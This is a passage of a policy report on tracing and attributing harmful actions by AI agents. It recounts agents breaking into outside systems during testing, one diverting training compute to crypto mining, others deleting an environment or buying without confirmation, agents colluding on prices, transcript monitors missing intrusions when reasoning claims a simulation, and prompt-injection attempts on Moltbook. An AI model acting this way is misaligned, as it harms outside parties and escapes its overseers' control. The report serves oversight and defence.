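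Google says it made sure the three companies knew about the incidents, and 凤凰网's *谷歌Gemini首次被曝突破测试环境 入侵三家公司系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the *Journal*'s story, adds that it informed US federal authorities. In the same account, Jack Cable, who runs the security firm Corridor, argues that such intrusions are a matter of public interest regardless of the damage they cause. Cable's argument is stronger than Google's, because Google judged its own model's conduct and then used that judgement to decide whether outsiders should hear of it. If every company does this, the public will be less likely to learn about incidents that companies are inclined to excuse.

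Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) had already made a similar complaint about the Meta case. In a letter, the office called misconfigurations unacceptable at these stakes and asked for federal testing standards and disclosure obligations, which are a matter for incident-reporting law.

### A statistics portal in Australia

In another case, an OpenAI model was researching the cost of public healthcare in Australia when it entered parts of a government statistics service that, according to the government, were not public. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that this happened on 18 June and that the model reached four government systems. OpenAI found the activity in mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs because of the Hugging Face incident.

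Services Australia, the agency that runs the service, learned of the incident twelve weeks after it happened, when OpenAI sent five paragraphs to a public inbox on 10 September. Nobody knew what had happened for about eight of those weeks, and OpenAI then knew for nearly four weeks before it told the agency. The agency also responded slowly. Staff read the email the next day, told the national cyber security authority four days later and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and text messages show further delays and worries in Canberra.

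How much harm the agent did is still disputed. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports the government's account that the agent accessed public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says it also wrote files to an internal server. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), OpenAI's published account does not corroborate his claim, and forensic investigators were still examining it in late September. Both sides say there is no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

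The service was built to let researchers and journalists download health statistics anonymously, without an account. Someone reading the agency's logs might have seen that something odd had happened in June, but would have been unlikely to trace it to OpenAI.

OpenAI has acknowledged that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Of the companies in these cases, it also faced the party with the most power to hold it to account, because the victim was a government, which can order an investigation and demand public answers.

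### Cases outside security testing

Intrusions by models under test are an unusual kind of harm, because the developer had told most of these models to attack something. Four other cases involve agents whose jobs did not include hacking.

The first happened during training at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Let It Flow* that a cloud firewall raised a burst of alarms about traffic from the servers on which they were training an agent. They first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. When the alarms kept recurring, they compared the times with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The agent had diverted some of the computing power to mining cryptocurrency, which none of its tasks called for. The researchers needed both records, because the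 alarms did not show that the agent was responsible, and without the alarms nobody had reason to search the many training episodes for a problem.

In December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, had a 13-hour interruption to a tool that customers in one Chinese region use to track their spending. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that Kiro had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon replied that the cause was user error. It said that an engineer had broader access permissions than intended, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand.

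Amazon's reply is right about the permissions, because an agent without permission to delete the environment could not have deleted it. It is less convincing on whether Kiro contributed. A person with the same permissions might have hesitated before deleting a live system, and an organisation loses that hesitation when it gives an agent an engineer's access. Amazon has since required a second person to review changes of this kind, which suggests it saw some value in human judgement there. The interruption was obvious at once, but the public learned of the agent's part in it only two months later, from journalists.

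In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at *The Washington Post*, asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. Operator bought a dozen for $31.43, including delivery and fees, with the card saved in his grocery account. OpenAI acknowledged that the agent should have asked for confirmation before paying. Fowler found out the same day because a purchase produces an order and a card charge that both reach the person paying, whereas a company gets no such notice when an agent copies its database.

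The data theft involved a connector that let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. Koi Security (2025) reported in *First Malicious MCP in the Wild* that a new version of the connector, which was not Postmark's own product, secretly sent a copy of every message to an outsider. Fifteen earlier versions had been harmless. Koi's software detected the change in the published code about a week after the release. The connector's author withdrew it without explanation, but this did not protect companies that had already installed it.

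Here the agent did everything correctly. Its harness would have recorded a call to send an email, with the right recipient and text, and a successful result. The tool itself copied the email, so even a complete log of the agent's actions would have looked normal. To discover this, somebody had to read the tool's code or monitor its outgoing traffic.

### How the cases compare

The delay in the table runs from the action to when somebody linked it to an AI agent or, for the email connector, discovered the theft. The last column covers whether a notice that the actor was an AI would have prevented the harm or revealed it sooner.

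| Action | Record that revealed it | Who found it | Delay | Who answered | Would "this is AI" have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Claude models enter three organisations' systems | Test transcripts | Anthropic | Up to about three months | Anthropic | No |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems | Test transcripts that the first search missed | Anthropic | About seven months | Anthropic | No |
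| Gemini enters three companies' systems | Not published, presumably test records | Irregular notified Google | About two months, and four until the public knew | Google, after press questions | No |
| Muse Spark enters a company's systems | Not published | Not published | Unknown | Meta, which blamed Irregular | No |
| OpenAI model enters an Australian government service | Training and evaluation records | OpenAI | About two months, and twelve weeks until the agency knew | OpenAI | No |
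| Agent in training at Alibaba mines cryptocurrency | Firewall alarms matched with training records | Alibaba's researchers | Unknown | The researchers, in their own paper | No |
| Kiro deletes an environment at Amazon | An outage | Amazon's engineers | Apparently short, but two months until the public knew | Amazon, which blamed user error | No, the engineers knew |
| Operator buys eggs | The order and card charge | The user | Same day | OpenAI | No, the user knew |
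| Email connector copies messages to an outsider | The connector's published code | Koi Security | About a week | Nobody | No |

Harmful actions came to light fastest when they affected someone who was bound to notice, or when outsiders could inspect the evidence. In the intrusions, the developer or its evaluation partner had the best records, while the victim had poor ones or none. None of the accounts describes a victim discovering an intrusion.

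### Would a notice have helped?

The last column barely varies, for two reasons. In the Kiro and egg cases, the people involved had chosen to use an AI agent and didn't need to be told they were using one. A question before the payment would have helped Fowler more than a label, and narrower permissions would have helped Amazon more. In the intrusions, there was nobody to read a label, because a company that doesn't notice a stranger copying its database won't notice a label on the stranger's requests either.

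A label naming the company behind the agent might have helped more, at least where someone was already suspicious. If the malicious package had carried a verifiable reference to Anthropic, PyPI's staff could have contacted the company on the day they removed it. Services Australia could have contacted OpenAI in June if it had noticed the activity and the requests had identified the company.

Even an identifier might have failed in the security tests. Anthropic believed that its test machines had no connection to the internet, so it had no reason to attach an identifier to their requests. An identifier would have covered these cases only if the harness had added it by default, even where the developer saw no need for it.

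### Incidents that nobody has found

The table can include only incidents that somebody has discovered, understood and made public. This creates a selection effect. If some types of incident are more likely to be discovered than others, the known cases give a distorted picture of which types are common. Suppose agents cause 100 intrusions and 1,000 unwanted purchases, and people discover half of the intrusions but only one in a hundred of the purchases. The public record will then hold 50 intrusions and 10 purchases, so purchases will look less common than intrusions when they are actually ten times as common.

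The cases of 2026 are particularly open to this distortion because so many go back to a single event. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face led to Anthropic's review and to the OpenAI review that uncovered the Australian case. OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September, when it was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). It disclosed another four in October. Two of those were "critical", but the company did not discover or disclose them until months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The number of known incidents therefore rose steeply in the second half of 2026. Much of that rise must have come from people starting to look, and several of the actions they found had happened before the search began.

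The search could also find cases only where records existed. AI developers keep transcripts of tests and training runs because they need them for research. A company that runs an agent for its customers may store much less and may have nobody with the time to reread it. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent large developers and underrepresent the many businesses that only use their models, so the table is not evidence that agents do most of their harm in laboratories.

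The search criteria also matter. Anthropic's filter looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, which is a sensible way to find intrusions. It would be little help in finding an agent that had permission to be online and used it badly, such as by booking the wrong flight or deleting the wrong customer's record. Such an action looks like thousands of correct ones, so somebody has to compare it with what the user wanted, and often only the user can do that.

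An agent's own words can also affect whether its actions are discovered. Anthropic tested whether one of its systems for reviewing stored transcripts would have flagged the first three incidents. In the Mythos 5 transcript, the system flagged only about 1% of actions, because the model's reasoning described the surroundings as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the tool calls and their results, the figure rose to about 50%. The system would have flagged the research model's intrusion, but probably only because that model had noticed the harm and described it. Such a review is most likely to find agents that describe the harm they do. The scan of 481 million transcripts is therefore less reassuring. It is good evidence that few obvious intrusions remain in that collection, but Claude judged the flagged transcripts and may have overlooked intrusions where the reasoning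 seemed innocent.

The delays are subject to a related bias. An incident that takes three years to discover cannot yet be in a table of cases from 2025 and 2026, so the typical delay is probably longer than the table shows. The January intrusion is a mild example. Anthropic reported in July that its earliest known incident dated from April, but a month later the earliest known incident was the January intrusion.

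One way to correct for these effects is to read a random sample of transcripts in full. An auditor could then estimate how often harm occurs, including harm that no filter describes. But the sample would have to be very large. In Anthropic's first search, six of 141,006 runs involved an intrusion, or about one in 23,500. To have a 95% chance of catching even one case at that frequency in a much larger collection, an auditor would have to read about 70,000 transcripts. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each lasted between 10 and 34 hours. No team of people could read 70,000 transcripts of that length, so AI systems would have to do the reading, and they can make the same mistake as the system that passed over Mythos 5.

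## What harm can many agents do together when nobody reads their exchanges?

The intrusions of 2026 left log entries that a reviewer could recognise as wrong, such as a login with stolen credentials. Other harms consist of actions that would each pass inspection, such as liking a post or raising a price by two cents. Even a complete log of one agent's work would give nobody a reason to investigate. The harm becomes visible only when somebody compares the actions of many agents, and usually no single party has records of them all.

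### False popularity

People treat counts of likes, shares and views as evidence of what other people think. Agents can inflate these counts without anyone intending it. If the travel company's agent compares forty hotels for one user, it opens forty pages. A booking site that counts page views may then label a hotel as in demand on the pages its human visitors see. Someone who wants to mislead people can inflate the counts deliberately by having thousands of agent accounts press "like".

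Labeling each like as an agent's would not help readers, who see only the total. It also would not show how many people are behind that total, which is what matters. A thousand likes are a fair record of human opinion if a thousand people each asked their own agent to like the post, but the count is false if one person runs all thousand agents.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), calls the second case a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. One of its examples is Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that drew wide attention in early 2026. Security researchers traced its more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, nearly 90 agents per person. A post on such a site can also contain instructions to upvote something, so an agent that reads it may add to a false count without its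 owner knowing.

The platform records each like, when it was made and the network address it came from. The companies that run the agents know which customer is behind each account. Someone would have to combine the two sets of records to count people instead of accounts. Without the companies' records, a platform can still look for groups of accounts that behave too much alike, as online marketplaces do to find fake reviews. Reid and colleagues also suggest limiting each person to one verified root identity, but note that such checks are hard to scale.

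It is unclear how much of this matters yet. Paid workers wrote fake reviews long before agents existed, and the Moltbook figure counts accounts without showing whether they changed anyone's mind. Still, a count is weak evidence of opinion once one person can easily add a thousand to it, even if nobody has done so in a particular case.

### Prices that nobody agreed on

The evidence on prices is much better. Many sellers already let software set their prices, and *Institutional AI* (2026) notes that automated repricing is so common on Amazon's marketplace that a substantial part of the competition there is between bots.

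Economists compare the results with two benchmarks. The competitive price is the one at which no seller could earn more by changing its own price alone. The monopoly price is what a single owner of all the sellers would charge. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulated a market with four sellers, where the competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. Each seller earned 0.08 per round if all of them charged the competitive price and 0.20 if all charged the monopoly price. But a seller that cut its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05 would earn 0.34. High prices therefore tend to collapse unless sellers expect a cut to cost them more later than it earns them now.

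The early experiments used Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which action brings the highest reward. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, a 2020 paper by Calvano and three co-authors, showed that such programs learned to charge above the competitive level without communicating. When one cut its price, the other punished it by lowering its own price for a while, then gradually returned to the higher price. Critics questioned whether this would happen in practice, since Q-learning needs long and costly training. Some also argued that the programs had not explored enough alternatives.

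Language models can keep prices above the competitive level without being trained to do so. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports an experiment in which two GPT-4 agents sold competing products for 300 rounds. In each round, an agent saw past prices and its own sales and profit, wrote notes for its next turn and set a price. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. The agents could not exchange messages and were not told that their rival was a machine. The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, and both led to prices above the competitive level. Prices were higher when the instructions repeated that profit came first than when they pointed out that a lower price usually sells more.

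To test one possible cause, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier rounds, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. The new prices were higher by an average of about 5% of the monopoly markup. In February 2026 they repeated the main experiment with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model. The average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price of 1.47 to the monopoly price of 1.92.

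Two identical agents in a market of two are a favourable case for high prices. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the conditions, using agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1:

| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two similar agents told to value long-run profit | 22% |
| Two, one of which cares only about the short term | 10% |
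| Two, one of which has less data on past prices | 7% |
| Two, one of which runs on a smaller model | 21% |
| One such agent and one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| Three similar agents | 36% |
| Four similar agents | 11% |
| Five similar agents | 3% |

Lee's experiment also varied the supplier, using the cheapest models from four companies. It ran each combination 20 times for 200 rounds. On a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% the monopoly profit, markets of four Claude agents reached 79%, four Gemini agents 72% and four DeepSeek agents 24%. A market with one agent from each company reached 2%, although three of its 20 runs ended near the monopoly profit. But a market of two Gemini and two Claude agents reached 92%, more than four agents of either model.

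These results partly support the sceptics, since agents don't raise prices wherever they meet and a market with many different sellers may be safe. But differences between agents may not be enough, because some pairs of models can make matters worse. In many real markets, a customer also has only two or three sellers within reach. Lee cites research by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations, where margins rose after both stations in a local pair had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. Reid and colleagues put the rise at roughly 36% in markets of two or three stations. The petrol stations show that the effect can occur outside a simulation, though their software did not use language models. Keppo and colleagues say that language-model pricing is too recent for comparable public data.

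A buyer who was told that an AI had set a price would still not know whether it was too high. The agent's notes may not show it either. Lee and Park (2026) found in *Faithful yet Collusive* that, across nine models, reading agents' stated reasoning was not enough to detect collusion. In Lee's experiment, GPT agents used words such as "collude" in only 0.1% of their notes, yet markets of four GPT agents had the highest average price of all, 2.62. This was so far above the monopoly price that many customers left and the sellers lost profit. The high price was probably the result of drift rather than collusion, but the remaining customers still paid more than a monopolist would have charged.

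Sometimes a person could detect collusion between agents just by reading their messages. In a simulated auction described in *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, agents with an optional chat openly agreed not to undercut each other. But agents might also coordinate in ways that a human reader would overlook, so a chat with no sign of collusion is only weak evidence that there was none.

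The evidence on prices is spread across several parties. Each seller knows its own costs and has its agent's instructions and notes. The marketplace has a record of all the prices and sales, but not of why the agents chose those prices. If several sellers rent the same model, its provider may process all their agents' reasoning without knowing that the sellers compete. An investigator would need at least the price histories, sales and costs to estimate the competitive price. With the model version, instructions and notes from a given day, the investigator could also restart the agents, insert a price cut by one seller and observe whether the others punish it, a test that nobody can run on human managers.

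Telling agents not to collude may not stop them. According to Lee, *Institutional AI* found that outside enforcement reduced collusion, while a ban written into the agents' instructions did not. But Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini agents responded to instructions to avoid collusion, so the effect probably depends on the model and the market. A marketplace should therefore not accept a seller's written instructions as proof that the seller's agent competes.

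### Errors that pass from agent to agent

A cascade starts when one agent accepts something false and passes it on as fact. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, measured how far a single error spreads in six common frameworks for building teams of agents. They gave the first agent in a team a plausible but outdated notice about a move to a new data source, then counted how many agents repeated the claim or relied on it. In five of the frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in some teams where one agent was assigned to review the others' work.

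Their model helps explain why. It assumes that each colleague who holds a false claim has a chance β of passing it on in a given round, so an agent with *k* such colleagues picks it up with probability 1 − (1 − β)^*k*. In teams where every agent talks to every other, the researchers estimated β at 0.37. At that rate, one such colleague would convince an agent 37% of the time and three would do so 75% of the time, even if all three were repeating the same original mistake. Agents then dropped the claim at an estimated rate of no more than 2.5% per round.

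How far an error spread also depended on where it began. In LangGraph, a framework in which a supervising agent hands out work, an error planted with the supervisor infected the whole team. When the error began with an ordinary worker, the infection rate was about 10%.

The experiment made spreading easy, because the notice was in the first agent's basic instructions, which models tend to trust. When the researchers sent a bare false claim as an ordinary message, it reached the final result in fewer than 12% of runs for almost every combination of framework and task. When they presented the claim as company policy, it succeeded in at least 85% of runs in five frameworks and in roughly a third to a half of runs in the sixth. An attacker can easily add a phrase like "per company policy", so the agents' resistance to the bare claim offers little protection.

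A stronger reason for doubt is that few companies have built teams like these. Reid and colleagues consulted businesses in mid-2026 and found that systems of agents designed to work together were still rare, apart from coding agents that start their own helpers. Customer-facing systems often had only one agent active at a time, which passed on the full context when it handed over a task. The high infection rates are therefore a risk of a particular design that most companies could still avoid.

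Cascades also occur outside such experiments. The AI Village is a public project in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. Reid and colleagues recount that in mid-2025, four of its agents were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When asked to look up the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

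Each step of that episode would look harmless in a log. One agent asks for a list, another creates a file, and two more search for its contents. Labeling the agents as AI would have changed nothing, because they all knew they were dealing with other AI agents. A note on the file recording who created it and from what source might have stopped the search on the first day.

Finding the origin of a cascade requires checking more than the messages, because a claim can also travel through stored notes and shared files. *CASPIAN* (2026) proposes a detector that follows influence across messages, memory, tool use and code execution together. Xie and colleagues built a checking layer that breaks every message into claims and compares them with claims already confirmed. It sends contradictions back to the sender and, depending on its settings, verifies uncertain claims or passes them on with a warning.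 The layer kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs.

That layer works only if every message passes through it. A company can arrange this for its own agents, but if the false claim came from a supplier's agent, the record of how it arose is in the supplier's systems. The company then knows when the error arrived and what its own agents did with it, while the supplier may not know there was an error.

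### A network made for agents

Moltbook was a site for agents to talk to each other. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counted 290,251 posts and 1,836,711 comments from the site's launch to 8 February 2026, after removing posts repeated more than a thousand times. Only 38,830 accounts had written a post, a small fraction of the site's claimed population.

Content could travel quickly in this network. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) found that agents were an average of 3.44 steps apart. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) reported that the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all interactions. A harmful post by a popular agent could therefore reach many others, much as an error does when it starts with a team's supervisor. But *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent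 Society?* found no accounts that stayed dominant, so a moderator could not simply watch a fixed list of popular agents.

It is doubtful that these agents were socialising. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that the site may have been a "thin simulacrum" of human behaviour, with little sustained exchange, and points out that short paths also arise in networks that are not meaningfully social. This is a good reason to distrust excited accounts of an agent society. It is less reassuring about safety, because a malicious instruction can spread without friendship or conversation if agents simply read it and act on it.

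People have tried to plant instructions for agents on Moltbook. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment that found 506 attempts within 72 hours, including 60 copies of one post from a single account. That is a small number relative to the site's total traffic, and it doesn't show how many agents obeyed. The site also had a flaw that let anyone edit an existing post without logging in, so a post that was harmless when somebody checked it could become harmful later.

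Moltbook came close to full disclosure, since everyone knew that its members were supposed to be agents. But an agent's owner still couldn't tell which posts were safe to read without knowing who controlled an account and whether anyone had changed its posts. The site's operator could supply some of this information from its account records and edit history. Meta acquired the site in March 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026), so responsibility for those records has passed to Meta.

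Studies of the public traffic can show what agents posted, but not what they did next. If an agent read a malicious post and then sent its owner's files to a stranger, the transfer would appear only in the records of the company running the agent, and perhaps in the recipient's. The number of attempts is known, but the amount of harm will remain unknown until somebody matches the time and text of such posts with later actions by the agents that read them.

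### Who could apply controls

Reid and colleagues sort the possible controls by how much authority anyone has over the agents involved. A company that runs all of the agents can do most of what is needed alone. It can make them pass information in fixed fields instead of free text, so that a missing date shows as an empty field and the next agent does not guess it. It can also check the final result against the original request, since the result can be wrong even if each agent did its own part correctly.

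In a marketplace or a partnership between companies, no participant can see the whole pattern. The participants would need to agree on what terms such as "deadline" or "authorised" mean, test their agents together before launch, and report incidents to each other. The operator could monitor all the agents and pause trading when their prices move together. It could also require a delay before large transactions become final, to give people time to step in. Reid and colleagues argue that the rules should make monitoring compulsory where collusion is a risk, because sellers profit from collusion and have little reason to look for it.

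Nobody has this authority on the open internet. A company can limit what its own agents can do and treat every outside message as untrusted. Tool publishers can sign their tools so that agents can check a tool's origin. But nobody runs a widely trusted service that issues identities to agents, and no operator can halt a cascade that crosses several platforms.

Reid and colleagues list these options but do not measure how well they work. Some could also conflict. Detecting coordinated prices requires data from competing sellers, but in experiments by Keppo and colleagues, two agents with equal access to price data kept prices 22% above the competitive level, compared with 7% when one had less access. A shared monitoring system that gave every seller a better view of its rivals could therefore contribute to the coordination it was meant to detect. To avoid this, the data would have to go to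 the marketplace or a regulator, and sellers should see no more than they already could.

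## Can a website tell which agent sent a request, and for whom?

A website can identify an agent by the name it gives, the network address it comes from or a digital signature on its requests, but even a signature usually identifies only a company. A marketplace that wants to count people instead of accounts, or a hotel that wants to ask about an unusual booking, needs to know which customer the agent serves. For that, it needs a delegation credential, a verifiable statement of who authorised the agent and what it may do. Payment systems are only beginning to support these credentials.

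### Names and addresses

The user-agent string is the weakest evidence. The travel company's harness could have sent the city guide an ordinary Chrome browser's string as easily as "TripAgent/2.1".

Many websites still rely on these names in robots.txt, a text file that lists which pages particular bots may visit. The convention dates from 1994. Compliance is voluntary, so a rule against ChatGPT-User affects only software that uses that name and whose operator chooses to obey it.

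In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) analysed 3.9 million requests to 36 of their university's websites, collected over 40 days. On one busy site, they posted three increasingly strict versions of robots.txt for two weeks each, and compliance fell as the rules became stricter. AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. Some apparent violations came from impostors using the name of a well-behaved bot. The researchers could follow 130 bots because those bots gave a name. Recognised bots accounted for about 42% of all sessions, and it is hard to know how many of the other sessions came from people.

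Search Engine World's *Do AI Assistants Actually Respect Your robots.txt?* describes a smaller test of 12 AI assistants. The testers gave each assistant two secret web addresses that no other page linked to, so any visit had to come from that assistant. The site's robots.txt file allowed one page and forbade the other. ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity did not fetch the forbidden page, but the other nine did. Only those three and Mistral's assistant properly identified themselves. Microsoft's Copilot used an outside scraping company, whose request looked like it came from an ordinary Chrome browser. Grok visited from 17 IP addresses in several countries, each time posing as a Mac browser.

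This was one round of tests on one site, and some AI companies argue that robots.txt doesn't apply when a user asks for a particular page. Still, the result suggests that counting agents by searching a log for their names may be unreliable. The assistants' accounts of their own activity were also unreliable. Perplexity's assistant told the testers that it could not open a page that, according to the server's log, it had just fetched.

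A network address is harder to fake, because the website sends its reply there and an impostor elsewhere would not receive it. A company can publish the addresses its agents use, and a website can compare each visitor's address with the list. ChatGPT and Perplexity passed this check in Search Engine World's test. Claude gave its real name, but the testers found no list of Anthropic's addresses. They could see only that the request came from Google's cloud, where anyone can rent a server.

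The check also fails for an agent that runs on its user's own computer. Its requests come from the same home connection as the user's, so no list can separate the two.

### How a signed request works

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The sender keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce one.

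RFC 9421, an internet standard from 2024, specifies how to sign chosen parts of a web request. Web Bot Auth is a group of drafts that apply this method to bots and agents. Meunier (2025), an engineer at the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, presented the first two drafts to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), the working group's version from September, defines a format for the sender's list of public keys, a fixed address where the sender publishes the list, and a header called Signature-Agent that helps a website find the keys.

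Suppose the travel company signs its agent's request to the city guide. In simplified form, with made-up keys, the request might look like this:

```
GET /oslo/central-hotels HTTP/1.1
Host: cityguide.example
User-Agent: Mozilla/5.0 (compatible; TripAgent/2.1)
Signature-Agent: "https://travelco.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path" "signature-agent");
   created=1801476000;expires=1801476060;keyid="k7Qd";tag="web-bot-auth"
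Signature: sig1=:mX4v...9Tg=:
```

The Signature-Input line lists the parts that the signature covers. "@method" is the word GET, "@authority" is the website's name and "@path" is the page. Before sending the request, the harness writes these parts out in a fixed order:

```
"@method": GET
"@authority": cityguide.example
"@path": /oslo/central-hotels
"signature-agent": "https://travelco.example"
"@signature-params": ("@method" "@authority" "@path" "signature-agent");
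   created=1801476000;expires=1801476060;keyid="k7Qd";tag="web-bot-auth"
```

It then signs this text with the travel company's private key and puts the result in the last line of the request.

The city guide's server reads the Signature-Agent line, downloads the list of public keys from travelco.example, which it can keep for later visits, and picks the key labelled "k7Qd". It rebuilds the text from the request as it arrived and checks the signature against it. If somebody changed the page name on the way, the rebuilt text will differ from what the travel company signed, and the check will fail. The two long numbers are times one minute apart, so a thief who copies the request cannot reuse it the next day.

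A valid signature is strong evidence that somebody with the travel company's private key signed the listed parts of the request and that nobody has altered them since. It does not protect anything missing from the list, so in this example somebody could still change the user-agent string without detection. For a purchase, the important details are usually in the body of the request. Unless the sender also signs a digest of the body, a short fingerprint that changes if the content does, an intermediary could change an order from two tickets to twenty undetected.

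The signature doesn't show that a sender will behave well, because a fraudster can register a domain for a few euros, publish a key and sign every request correctly. It does give the website a stable name for the sender, so the website can use the sender's past behaviour to decide whether to block or trust it. The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a related draft, would let senders publish a description of themselves, including their purpose and how often they expect to make requests, but a fraudster could publish one too.

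A signature doesn't prove that the user consented either. The harness signs whatever the agent sends, including a booking the agent makes by mistake or because a malicious page tricked it.

### A token that still works

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) illustrates the problem of consent with a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders it anyway. The retailer has a record of an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task the user set.

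The mistake gets through because of how websites usually delegate access. Under OAuth, a widely used standard, a user approves an application once, and the application receives an access token, a piece of data it presents to use the service. If the user approved purchases weeks ago, the token still permits checkout, even though today's instruction forbids buying. The retailer checks that the token is valid and sells the shirt. It cannot see the ban on buying, which exists only in the provider's systems. A signed request would not help, because it would only confirm that the order came from the provider.

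Luitel proposes that the provider turn the instruction into limits that other companies' software can check. The user approves them before the agent starts, and the provider signs them in a record that also identifies the account, the agent and the task. A made-up record for the shirt might contain:

```
{"task": "t-58c1", "account": "a-9920", "agent": "shop-run-207",
 "allow": ["search"], "deny": ["buy", "delegate_buying"],
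 "valid_minutes": 15}
```

At checkout, the retailer verifies the signature, compares the order with the limits and refuses the sale, even though the token is valid. Every request includes the task reference, "t-58c1", and each company stores it so an investigator can match the retailer's record with the provider's and the payment service's. The reference alone gives the agent no authority. If the agent passes work to a second agent, it must also pass on the reference and the limits. The provider also keeps the user's original words, so an investigator can check whether the limits matched them.

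This is a sound answer to the shirt problem, but it moves some of the risk to the translation of the user's words into limits. "A central hotel" or "nothing too expensive" is harder to translate than "do not buy it", and approving a structured version of every request would tire users, as other approval requests do. The retailer also has to trust the provider, which both interprets the instruction and signs the result.

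Users could reduce this dependence by signing the limits directly in a digital wallet like those the EU plans, an app that holds credentials and presents them on request. But if the agent could operate the wallet without asking the user, the signature would be no better evidence of consent than the old token.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) implements part of such a system. According to Luitel, its records can show what limits the user approved and what information each participant received. AP2 does not specify who bears the loss when something goes wrong, how long companies must keep their evidence, or how anyone can retrieve it.

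US policy is at an earlier stage. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user delegated authority to an agent. Luitel points out that the bill would not expressly require a chain of evidence across the companies involved. NIST's draft plan from February starts with agents inside organisations and leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, such as a shopping agent at a retailer's checkout.

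### Model, instance and person

People who ask which agent did something may want to identify a model, a running instance, or a person or organisation. The model is the trained system, which thousands of companies may use at once. Identifying it helps if a fault affects every agent built on it, but is almost no help in finding out who booked a particular room. An instance is one run of an agent, with its own task, memory and permissions, and nobody can stop it or find its log without identifying it. Issuing a refund or a fine requires identifying a person or organisation.

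The table compares what a website can learn from each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | Model | Instance | Company running the agent | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | Only if the sender names it | No | Unverified | No |
| Address on a published list | No | No | Yes | No |
| Signed request | No | Only if each instance has its own key | Yes, as the holder of a domain | No |
| User's login | No | No | No | Yes, as an account |
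| Delegation credential of the kind Luitel describes | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes | Yes, possibly under a pseudonym |

The travel company could replace its model and keep signing with the same key, and the change would not be visible to the city guide. This is reasonable for most purposes, since the travel company is responsible for the booking whichever model it used. But it is a drawback for a researcher who wants to know whether one model causes more failed bookings than another.

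Identifiers also have to match across companies. Luitel found in years of data-breach records that a single organisation's history split into several incomplete ones whenever its identifiers changed. A retailer may recognise an agent's provider but not the particular agent, while the payment service may know the same customer under a different label. An investigator then cannot connect the two companies' records of the purchase, even though each has an identifier.

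### How many agents identify themselves

At the end of 2025, few agents reliably identified themselves to websites. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, documented 30 prominent agents chosen from 95 candidates. To be included, an agent had to work with little supervision, use tools to change things, be publicly available and usable without programming, and have either a large audience or an important developer. Twelve were chat applications, five worked mainly through a browser and thirteen were platforms for automating business tasks.

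Seven experts filled in 45 fields for each agent. They used only public information and correspondence with the developers, and did not test how the agents behaved. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page reports that 23% of the companies responded to a request for corrections, but only four offered substantive comments.

| Finding, as of 31 December 2025 | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI | 21 |
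| No clear statement about robots.txt, tests for human visitors or methods of web access | 16 |
| Stable user-agent strings and published address ranges | 7 |
| User-agent strings like Chrome's, sent from home or local addresses | 6 |
| Cryptographically signed requests | 1 |

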